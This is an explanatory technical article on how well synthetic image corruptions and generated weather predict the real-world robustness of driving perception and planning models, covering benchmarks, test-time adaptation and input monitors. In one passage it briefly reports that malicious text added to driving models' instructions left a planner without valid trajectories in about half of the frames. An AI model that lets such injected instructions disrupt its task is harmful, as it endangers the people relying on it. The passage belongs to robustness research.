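### Comparing the two kinds of test

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and real conditions directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took 26 combinations of segmentation architecture and backbone, all trained on Cityscapes, and scored each one on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

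| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other. That share is 58% for the overall means and 75% for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night.

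Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". Their own results contradict this for two of the three conditions that they matched with an artificial counterpart. They couldn't match rain, because ImageNet-C doesn't include it. Their data do support the narrower claim they make elsewhere in the paper, which covers only comparisons between models. They also admit there that artificial fog and brightness are poor substitutes.

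The result for night is weak because the brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker. The result for fog is probably weak because artificial fog doesn't thicken with distance. More surprisingly, frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. These tests may mainly measure how well a model copes with disturbed images in general, with resemblance to a particular kind of weather mattering less.

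If so, the developer may not need the corruptions at all, since the score on clean images might predict performance in real weather equally well. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't report that comparison, but *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reports it for 40 models trained on Cityscapes. The score in real fog had a correlation of 0.78 with the clean score, 0.70 with the score in ImageNet-C's fog, and 0.82 with the score in fog from a physics-based simulator. However, the clean score predicted performance at night poorly.

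The correlations of 0.70 and 0.349 for ImageNet-C's fog come from different sets of models. A set that includes some very weak models tends to produce a higher correlation, because almost any test can separate very weak models from very strong ones. Chance may also explain some of the difference. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.349 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.65.

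### The right ranking with the wrong error rate

Even a perfect correlation would not tell a developer how often a model fails. For scores $x_i$ in artificial fog and $y_i$ in real fog, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Multiplying every $y_i$ by five multiplies the top and the bottom by five, so $r$ stays the same. Here is an invented example with the share of pedestrians that three detectors miss:

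| Detector | Missed in artificial fog | Missed in real fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 20% |
| C | 6% | 30% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and both tests rank A first and C last. A developer who only wanted to choose the best of the three detectors could rely on the artificial test. But if a safety requirement allows a detector to miss at most 5% of pedestrians, A and B pass in artificial fog while all three fail in real fog, where even A misses 10%.

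The developer could measure these three detectors in real fog, find that the errors are five times as high, and apply that factor to a fourth detector. This requires the real photographs that the artificial test was supposed to replace, and the fourth detector may have a different factor. The drop from clean scores to bad-weather scores also varies between models. The model in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 81.9% on clean Cityscapes images and 61.9% on ACDC without adaptation. HRNet scored only 1.5 points lower on Cityscapes but more than 26 points lower on ACDC.

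### When clean accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

In image classification, such a conversion sometimes works very well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained a wide range of models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images. They converted each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, using the function $\Phi^{-1}$. In many cases the models then fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the simplest version of their theory, the line has the form

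$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on unfamiliar images}) \approx k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar images})$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.5. A model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar images, which corresponds to 2 standard deviations, drops to 1 standard deviation, or 84.1%. A weaker model with 84.1% on familiar images drops to 69.1%. Because these drops are predictable, a developer who knew the line could estimate each model's error rate as well as rank the models.

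Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images doesn't always follow a line, though. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, a line explained 99% of the variation for artificial fog but only 44% for one kind of random noise. In a medical test, models that were 95% accurate on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on images from a new one. For wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models that do better on familiar images do worse on unfamiliar ones.

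Finding the line normally takes labelled images from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses how often two networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same one. A carmaker might therefore be able to estimate a model's accuracy in fog from unlabelled recordings, though it would still have to collect them in real fog.

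### Why the studies seem to disagree

Scores on two tests can correlate only because clean accuracy affects both. In Loiseau and colleagues' study, clean scores had a correlation of 0.78 with scores in real fog. Suppose they also had a correlation of 0.90 with scores in artificial fog. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.78 × 0.90, or 0.70, between scores in the two kinds of fog, which is what the study found. In that case, adding the artificial fog scores to the clean scores would not have helped a developer predict performance in real fog.

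Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed this effect. They defined a model's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on standard images, $\text{acc}_2$ the accuracy on changed ones, and $\beta$ the changed-image accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically reach. Take one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models typically fall from 80% to 68% and from 90% to 80%, the first model has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4. The second is still slightly more accurate on the changed images, but only because it started out so much better.

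Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers. Among those with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Most training methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on unmodified images from new sources. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but even the best such model only reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

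This correlation is compatible with Agnihotri and colleagues' 0.759 because the two figures measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, which include each model's general quality, while Taori and colleagues subtracted what clean accuracy would predict. The real images also differed. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and there is little reason to expect a model that copes well with artificial snow to be unusually good at recognising them. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that artificial snow is a bad guide to real snow. Someone could test this by calculating effective robustness for Agnihotri and colleagues' models on both kinds of snow, since all the models were trained on Cityscapes.

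### Generated weather as a closer substitute

Image generators can produce weather that looks more realistic than the standard corruptions. Loiseau and colleagues trained an add-on for the generator Stable Diffusion to draw street scenes from Cityscapes label maps, which specify the class of every pixel, and then added "in fog" or "in snow" to the text prompt. This required no ACDC images, and the label maps already provided the labels for the generated images.

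The 40 models' scores on the generated images correlated at 0.77 to 0.86 with their scores in the four real conditions of ACDC. With a larger generator, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.90. The advantage over scores on clean images was greatest at night, when the correlation was 0.85, more than twice that of the clean scores. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result.

The prediction was less reliable for individual classes. In fog, the correlation was 0.56 for pedestrians and 0.27 for riders, so the generated images could rank models fairly well overall but poorly on recognising riders. The labels may also be wrong if the generator fails to draw a small pedestrian that the label map includes. Loiseau and colleagues recommend using the method to discard weak models before testing the rest on real data. They can imagine it replacing real data one day, but their evidence so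 far concerns rankings.

Newer systems edit the weather in existing recordings. *WeatherEdit* (2025) adds fog, rain or snow at a chosen severity and keeps it consistent between frames and cameras, so it suits tests of a whole car better than single images do. *RealWeather* (2026) learns from real videos of bad weather and can reproduce tyre spray. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) combines computer graphics with a video generator and suggests that this could help diagnose perception failures in future. It also acknowledges that adding heavy fog while preserving the distant background is hard. If the edit erased a distant pedestrian, the test would wrongly count a missed detection, and if it left the pedestrian too visible, the detector would look safer than it is.

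Generated weather can also be used for training. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds wet road surfaces as well as falling rain. In one experiment, training on these images raised a network's mIoU on real rainy ACDC images from 35.5% to 39.3%, while its score on clean Cityscapes images fell from 71.6% to 70.3%. The gain shows that the network learned something about real rain from the generated images. However, a network could learn from them even if they were much easier than real rain, and a test made from them would then understate its errors in real rain.

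A developer could use ACDC's paired images to check directly whether a model's error rates are similar in generated and real fog. ACDC includes separate labels for 1,503 of its clear images. The developer could add generated fog to one of these images, run the model on it, and compare the errors with those on the real foggy image of the same place. Cars and pedestrians will have moved between the two recordings, so the comparison would need many pairs. The generated fog would also have to be as dense as the real fog. If the model missed about the same share of pedestrians in both, the developer would have some reason to trust the generated images for that model and that density of fog.

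## How degraded images change the driving decision

A detection score counts every object, but only some objects affect how a car should drive. If fog hides all the vehicles beyond a motorway's central barrier, a detector's mAP falls sharply while the correct path stays the same. But if a smear of mud hides one child at the kerb, the car drives on when it should brake, even though the mAP over thousands of pedestrians barely changes. Researchers therefore also run the driving software on degraded images and either score the path it plans or let it drive.

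*Hidden Hazards* (2026) used familiar corruptions, controlled where they fell in the image relative to the hazard, and measured whether the driving plan allowed for what the camera could no longer see. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* compared how far corruption moved CLIP's internal representation of a road scene with how much it changed a hazard score based on that representation. The two were closely linked for some corruptions, but others changed the hazard score a lot and the representation only modestly, so the amount of change inside a network isn't a reliable guide to danger. Most corruptions made the model miss hazards, while covering part of the image caused false alarms.

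### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the software plans a path for each moment of a recorded drive, but its plans don't change the recording. The usual scores are the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions, and the share of plans that would have hit something. In a closed-loop test, the software controls a car, usually a simulated one, so its actions affect the images it receives next.

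Suppose fog makes the software choose a heading one degree too far to the right at 50 km/h. After four seconds, the planned position is about a metre off. An open-loop test starts the next plan from the human driver's position again, whereas in a closed-loop test the car is actually a metre too far to the right, and its camera has a view that may be missing from the training data.

Good open-loop scores don't guarantee good driving. In results compiled by *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), the planner UniAD had an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres and a closed-loop driving score of 45.8 out of 100. The planner TCP-traj had more than twice the error (1.70 metres) but a higher driving score (59.9), although it had also learned from an expert driving program. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance in detail.

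Those driving scores come from *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a closed-loop benchmark introduced because comparisons with recorded drives did not fully reflect driving performance. It has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each about 150 metres long according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The best systems have almost reached the maximum on undegraded images. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), using a model called AutoMoT, scores 97.7 on Bench2Drive but 87.4 on Fail2Drive, a collection of rarer situations.

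NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. The software plans four seconds of driving from real images, and a simulator moves the car along that plan while all other road users move as they did in the recording. The result is the PDMS, for which each component runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{PDMS} = 100 \times NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for keeping a safe time to collision and $C$ for comfort. An otherwise perfect plan that makes only 80% of the expected progress scores 100 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 91.7. The same plan scores 0 if it leaves the drivable area.

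Much of the PDMS depends on choosing a good path, even when the software knows exactly where everything is. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested planners that received the true positions of other road users instead of finding them in images. The best two scored 87.9 and 87.5, while the strongest sensor-based system in the comparison scored 84.0. Some camera-based models now score above 90, partly because their developers train them on the score itself. A gap of a few points can therefore come from planning style as easily as from perception.

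### Ten model families under the same corruptions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs a driving trajectory and is built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) brought ten families of VLA models into one test system. Earlier comparisons were unreliable because the models used different evaluation code, and some papers reported the best of several plans, chosen using the correct answer. Choosing the best of six plans this way added 0.90 to 1.34 points for several models, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier methods. Fu and colleagues scored one plan per scene because a car on the road has no correct answer to choose with.

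Fu and colleagues' software degrades the raw camera images before any model processes them, so every model receives equally degraded images. The five main corruptions are blur, halved brightness, motion blur, heavy JPEG compression and noise. They based this choice partly on DriveDegrade, a benchmark by Que and Yao that measures how much degradation camera-only planners tolerate. They also tested artificial fog, rain, snow and overexposure. The table shows results for six released models on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes.

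| Model | Clean PDMS | Mean loss, blur and dimming | Mean loss, motion blur, JPEG and noise | PDMS in fog | PDMS in snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 90.7 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 88.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 1.44 | 2.18 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 2.25 | 1.60 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 7.18 | 4.48 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
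| NoRD (before reinforcement learning) | 76.6 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 71.9 | 73.2 |

The first five models score within two points of each other on clean images but more than 30 points apart in snow. A developer who chose AutoVLA over OneVL for its slightly higher clean score would get a far worse planner in snow.

Fu and colleagues also ranked 11 models on clean images and again under each corruption. In snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order and 38 kept it. This gives a Kendall's rank correlation of (38 − 17)/55, or 0.38, where 1 would mean that no pair had swapped.

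The paper's conclusion that clean accuracy does not predict robustness is fair for snow, but the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy was 0.85 for noise and 0.78 for the average over all nine corruptions. Some changes in rank also mean little because the models were almost tied on clean images, but AutoVLA's fall from sixth place to last in fog and snow did not result from a near-tie.

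### Training on bad images, then rewarding good plans

Developers usually train these models in two stages. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded human trajectories. In reinforcement learning, it proposes several trajectories for each scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Fu and colleagues retrained the ReCogDrive planner by imitation, using equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images. Its average loss under blur and dimming fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, and its score on clean images did not drop. In one training run, the average loss under corruptions missing from training also fell, by 0.61 points. Almost all of that improvement was under motion blur, which is similar to the blur used in training, and there was hardly any under JPEG compression or noise.

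Reinforcement learning raised the retrained planner's clean score from 86.8 to 91.1, but it also increased the loss under blur and dimming from 0.38 to 0.84 points, undoing about a quarter of the robustness gained from training on corrupted images. Most of that gain remained, since a planner that had never trained on corrupted images lost 2.42 points after the same reinforcement learning. Under blur, the planner lost 0.58 points for time to collision and 0.28 for at-fault collisions, but gained 0.29 for progress. It kept making progress with a smaller safety margin, and the total score understates the loss of safety because the gain in progress partly offsets it.

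Reinforcement learning reduced Qwen-Drive's loss under blur and dimming by 1.04 points but increased NoRD's by 0.60. Adding corrupted images to the reinforcement learning stage helped planners that hadn't already trained on such images, but was less useful for those that had.

Fu and colleagues built their final model, DriveBase+, on a larger vision-language model and trained both it and the planner on degraded images before reinforcement learning. DriveBase+ scores 91.3 on clean images and loses only 0.31 points under blur and dimming. In artificial snow it scores 86.0, a loss of more than five points. The larger version of ReCogDrive, without any of this training, scores 85.1.

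### Changing the appearance and keeping the road

When a planner fails on rainy recordings from another city, the cause could be the rain or an unfamiliar junction. To separate the two, *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to redraw 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, sunset, dust and an old photograph. The roads and vehicles stay in place, so the correct path is the same in every version.

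They tested three planners and two ways of making each more robust. The first was to add images in five of the styles to the training data and keep the other five for testing. The second was to replace the part of the network that processes images with DINOv3, a vision foundation model, kept frozen during training. The table shows how much of its score each version lost in the five test styles. The score is an extended PDMS that also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

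| Planner | Original | Trained on five other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

All three original planners performed worse on degraded images, although nothing on the road had changed. Freezing the foundation model helped, as it did in the segmentation experiments with Rein. A planner using a smaller DINOv3 lost 2.2% when the model was frozen and 7.5% when it was fine-tuned.

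These results are weaker evidence about real snow than the style's name suggests, because Wang and colleagues deliberately preserved the content of each scene, while real snow can hide the lane markings and the car ahead. A planner with a frozen foundation model may recognise a snow-covered street very well and still be unable to find a pedestrian hidden by the snow.

### Degraded cameras in closed-loop driving

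Bench2Drive-Robust extends Bench2Drive to problems a car might have in use. According to *Hidden Hazards*, it tests models under camera stream failures, errors in the car's estimate of its own motion, and control delays. Delay deserves its own test because large models are slow. Fu and colleagues found that ReCogDrive takes about 0.6 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor. A car at 60 km/h travels about 10 metres in that time.

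*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested five driving models on ten Bench2Drive routes, with clean images and with Gaussian noise at the highest of five severities. It then repeated the noisy runs with a method that adapts the model during the drive.

| Model | Driving score: clean | Noisy | Noisy, adapted | Routes with a collision: clean | Noisy | Noisy, adapted |
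| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 60% | 70% | 60% |

SparseDriveV2 drove much better than TCP-traj with clean images but worse with noisy ones. With only ten routes, one extra collision changes a figure by ten percentage points, so the table can show only large effects.

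Tests outside the simulator also found large effects. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) ran a driving model and a fine-tuned version of it three times each in several conditions. In normal conditions, the original completed all its runs and strayed only about 16% further from the intended path, on average, than the fine-tuned version. In the runs with wet ground, mud, sun or raindrops, the original failed 11 times out of 12 by colliding, oversteering or leaving the road, while the fine-tuned version completed all 12. A developer who compared the two only in normal conditions might have thought them nearly equal.

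### Adapting the model during the drive

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, without labels and without knowing in advance which degradation will occur. Fang and colleagues change only a few scale and offset values inside the network, about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million parameters. At each step, their method tries to reduce

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert^2, \qquad H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

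Here $q_i$ is the model's confidence in one of its $N$ perception outputs, such as "there is a pedestrian here". The entropy $H$ is highest at a confidence of 0.5 and falls towards zero as the confidence approaches 0 or 1. In the second part, $p$ is the car's current position, $\hat{p}$ is the position the model predicted for this moment from an earlier image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The method keeps a change only if it brings $\hat{p}$ closer to $p$.

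Entropy minimisation and the position check each have a weakness. If fog has reduced the confidence for a real pedestrian to 0.3, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to reduce that confidence further, so the model more confidently predicts that nobody is there. The position check is meant to prevent such mistakes, but it works best on recordings, where the car's motion shows how a human driver handled the situation. When the model is driving, the car follows the model's own plans, so even a bad plan can perfectly match where the car ends up.

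On NAVSIM, severe noise cut DiffusionDrive's PDMS from 88.0 to 78.1, and adaptation raised it to 78.9, recovering about 8% of the loss. Across seven planners, adaptation recovered an average of 9.3%. NAVSIM allows only one adaptation step per scene. On the longer nuScenes recordings, adaptation recovered an average of 36.4% of the added trajectory error and 30.0% of the added collisions.

The 36.4% average overstates the typical recovery because it includes 94.8% for CoIRL-AD, whose error had risen by only two centimetres. The other five planners averaged about 25%. In the closed-loop runs, adaptation raised all five driving scores, but where Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score. For now, the results suggest that some of the loss can be recovered, but they are weaker evidence that a car can rely on recovering it.

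### Robust because it ignores the camera

A planner that does not use its camera images is unaffected by fog. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that some planners barely got worse on nuScenes recordings when their cameras were blanked. They also received the car's own speed and acceleration, which alone were enough to match planners that used images. Relying on speed and acceleration works most of the time, because a car doing 50 km/h will usually be about 28 metres further on in two seconds, but it fails when someone steps into the road.

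Other planners do depend on their images. In *Bridging Past and Future*, blank images raised the planner's average trajectory error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front camera working, the error was 0.68 metres and the collision rate was 0.22%.

Fu and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing every camera image with plain grey. DriveBase+ fell from 91.3 to 53.0, so it relies heavily on its images, but a planner can still earn more than half of the points on NAVSIM without any visual information. The NoRD model in the table above fell by only 18.6 points, to about 58. Its average loss of 0.30 under motion blur, compression and noise therefore seems to reflect limited use of the camera more than robustness. After reinforcement learning, it used its images more, and its losses under corruption grew.

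Fluent answers from vision-language models can mask the same problem. DriveBench, introduced in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), tests 12 such models on more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes, with clean, corrupted or missing images. The models' answers scored about as well with no image as with a clean one. The models could often produce a plausible answer from the question and general knowledge, such as that a car should slow down near a crossing. One of the benchmark's grading rubrics gives 40 of 100 points for the predicted action and the rest for qualities such as reasoning and clarity, so a well-written guess can score well. The models could recognise a corrupted image, but usually mentioned the corruption only when asked directly.

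A developer who wants to use a small drop in score as evidence of robustness should also test the planner with blank images. If the planner scores nearly as well without images, its good result in fog is weak evidence of robust vision.

### Rare collisions in a small average loss

An average loss of one PDMS point can mean that every plan became slightly slower, or that about 1.1% of plans fell from a typical score of 91 to zero. On NAVSIM's test set, the second case would mean 133 scenes with a collision or a departure from the road. Even the 0.31 points that DriveBase+ loses under blur and dimming could come from 41 such scenes. Scores can fall this abruptly because tiny differences in a plan can decide whether it fails. When Fu and colleagues drew six plans per scene from DriveBase+, the best and worst scores differed by at least 50 points in 153 scenes, and in 143 of these the two plans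 were never more than a metre apart.

The collision component of the score is more informative than the total. Severe noise lowered DiffusionDrive's PDMS by 11%, from 88.0 to 78.1. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.2 to 90.4, so its shortfall from a perfect 100 grew twelvefold, from 0.8 points to 9.6. Adaptation reduced that shortfall only to 8.8.

Average trajectory error can also hide collisions. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested planners on 5,689 nuScenes frames under six kinds of sensor corruption, each at three severities. The table shows the results for motion blur.

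| Planner | Trajectory error: clean | Motion blur | Collision rate: clean | Motion blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 1.18 m | 0.13% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.96 m | 0.22% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.77 m | 0.29% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.53 m | 0.18% | 0.22% |

UniAD's trajectory error nearly doubled, while its collision rate rose ninefold. Liao and colleagues divide the degraded collision rate by the clean one, but this ratio can be misleading, as it was for detectors. OpenEMMA's collision rate barely changed under blur, but on clean images it was already more than four times UniAD's. In the dark, OpenEMMA's rate again barely changed, but at 0.55% it was higher than UniAD's 0.35%.

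A planner can also fail to produce a usable plan. When Liao and colleagues added malicious text to the models' instructions, the version of RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar gave no valid trajectory in 2,916 of the 5,689 frames, or about half. The collision rate fell, but it covers only valid plans. Even with a penalty for invalid outputs, the final figure was 101%, where 100% means no worse than normal. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every invalid output a score of zero.

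Because the clean and degraded images show the same scenes, a developer can count how many plans were safe with the clean image but ended in a collision with the degraded one. The developer can then examine those scenes one by one to see whether the car hit a parked van at walking pace or a cyclist at 60 km/h.

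## Detecting failing cameras, and the investigation of Tesla

A car whose planner would hit a cyclist in thick fog can still be safe if other software detects the fog in time and slows the car or warns the driver. Researchers have measured how often this software, called degradation detection, misses bad images. The US road safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's version warned drivers too late or not at all.

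### Measuring how unusual an image is

A driving model produces an output for every image, even a completely grey one. An input monitor is separate software that compares each camera image with the driving model's training images and raises an alarm if the image is too different, or "out-of-distribution". Because the monitor learns only from ordinary images, it could in principle also detect types of degradation that nobody foresaw.

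Comparing pixels directly wouldn't work, because two photographs of the same street a second apart differ in almost every pixel. Instead, a pretrained network first turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, its features $f$. The simplest monitor averages the features of all the training images to get $\bar{f}$, and scores a new image by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

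$$s(f) = \frac{f\cdot\bar{f}}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert\bar{f}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when an image's features point in the same direction as the average, and it falls as they diverge. Suppose there are only two features and the average is (0.8, 0.6). An image with features (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, and one with (0, 1) scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm only for the second image.

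An average is a poor summary if the training images fall into separate groups. Say that one feature has values near 0.2 for images from tunnels and near 0.8 for open streets, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group, and that the groups are equally large. The average is 0.5. A foggy image with a value of exactly 0.5 would look perfectly normal to a monitor that measured the distance to the average, though no training image was anything like it. A density score avoids this mistake by estimating how common such features were in training. A Gaussian mixture model, for example, describes the training features as $K$ overlapping clusters:

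$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(f;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of images in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ is its spread. The foggy image is six standard deviations from both centres, so the density there is about 33 million times lower than at the centre of either cluster.

A normalising flow can describe more complicated shapes. It is a network $g$ that learns to reshape the cloud of training features into a standard normal distribution, whose density has a simple formula. The density of the original features is then

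$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}(g(f);0,I)\;\lvert\det J_g(f)\rvert$$

The last factor corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $f$.

### False alarms and misses

Any threshold trades false alarms against misses. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) compared monitors built on four families of foundation models. The monitors learned what is normal from the Cityscapes training images and, for the tests on real bad weather, from clear ACDC images as well. For each test, the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of new normal images and raised false alarms on the other 5%. The table shows the percentage of abnormal images that each monitor missed at that threshold. All four monitors used a normalising flow.

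| Features from | Light artificial fog | Denser artificial fog | Artificial lens flare | Artificial drops on the lens | Real rain | Real snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 36 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 35 | 4 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 48 | 10 | 35 | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 52 | 9 | 33 | 0 | 58 | 34 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 83 | 54 | 80 | 35 | 58 | 28 |

Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, gave the best results overall. It missed no more than 8% of the real images taken in fog or at night. It caught every image with artificial drops on the lens but missed about a third of the images of real rain, so a test on artificial rain alone would not have revealed the problem. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial images show drops directly on the camera, while the real ones show only rain in the street.

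The choice of density model mattered as much as the choice of network. When Keser and colleagues kept the Grounding DINO features but replaced the normalising flow with a Gaussian mixture, the detector missed 79% of the light fog and 60% of the real rain.

DINOv2 did worst in most columns, although it was the strongest starting point in the segmentation tests on unfamiliar streets. Perhaps both results have the same cause. If a network's features barely change when it rains, a segmentation model can still use them to label a wet road correctly, but a monitor can't use them to detect the rain. A carmaker might therefore need one network for driving and another for monitoring.

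Keser and colleagues conclude that foundation models clearly outperform other features and older detection methods, but their results support this better for unusual objects than for weather. When both used a ResNet-50 and a normalising flow, a monitor with features from ordinary ImageNet training missed 25% of the images with denser fog, while one with CLIP features missed 53%. GradNorm, an older method that examines the driving model's own gradients, missed only 6% of those fog images and none of the images with drops on the lens. However, it missed 94% of the images with artificially inserted objects, compared with 2% for the best foundation-model monitor.

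A false alarm rate of 5% is far too high for a car, because at 30 frames a second it means 5,400 false alarms per hour of clear weather. Suppose that fog affects 1% of driving time and the monitor misses 8% of foggy images. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 92 of the 100 foggy ones and 495 of the 9,900 clear ones, so 84% of its alarms are false, and a driver would soon learn to ignore them.

The software could wait for ten alarms in a row before reacting, but successive frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one will usually trigger it in the next. Ten false alarms in a row are therefore far more likely than they would be if the errors were independent. Waiting also takes a third of a second, in which a car on a motorway travels about 10 metres. Engineers can instead lower the false alarm rate by moving the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more fog than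 the table shows.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A driving model can still interpret an unfamiliar image correctly. Keser and colleagues also tested their monitors on the Indian Driving Dataset, where the Grounding DINO monitor with a normalising flow flagged virtually every image at the same threshold. In a car sold in India, this monitor would raise alarms almost constantly, even on streets where the driving model worked well, until the manufacturer retrained the monitor on Indian images.

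Keser and colleagues tested whether the score also reflects danger. They ranked the Indian images by how familiar the monitor rated them, discarded the least familiar, and measured how well a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes performed on the rest.

| Share of images kept | mIoU |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 46.9% |
| 25% | 49.4% |

The score rises steadily, so familiarity does give some information about errors, but the gain is small for the number of images rejected. After the monitor had rejected three-quarters of the images, the model still scored only 49.4% on the rest. That is far too low for safe driving, and a car can't discard three-quarters of what its cameras record.

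A missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. A smear of dirt that hides a child changes the features of the whole image very little, so a monitor that scores the entire image may not flag it. The useful figure for a safety case would be the share of the driving model's dangerous errors that the monitor catches in time. To measure it, a developer has to run the model and the monitor on the same labelled images, because the monitor's success at recognising fog is a poor guide to that share.

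The detector and the monitor may also fail together. Suppose the detector misses a vehicle in 1% of foggy images and the monitor fails to detect the fog in 8%. If these failures are independent, both occur in only 0.08% of foggy images. If they tend to occur in the same images, which is plausible when both systems use the same camera, the figure could be as high as 1%. A developer who assumes independence and multiplies the two rates could understate the risk by a factor of up to 12.5.

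### A three-second warning at motorway speed

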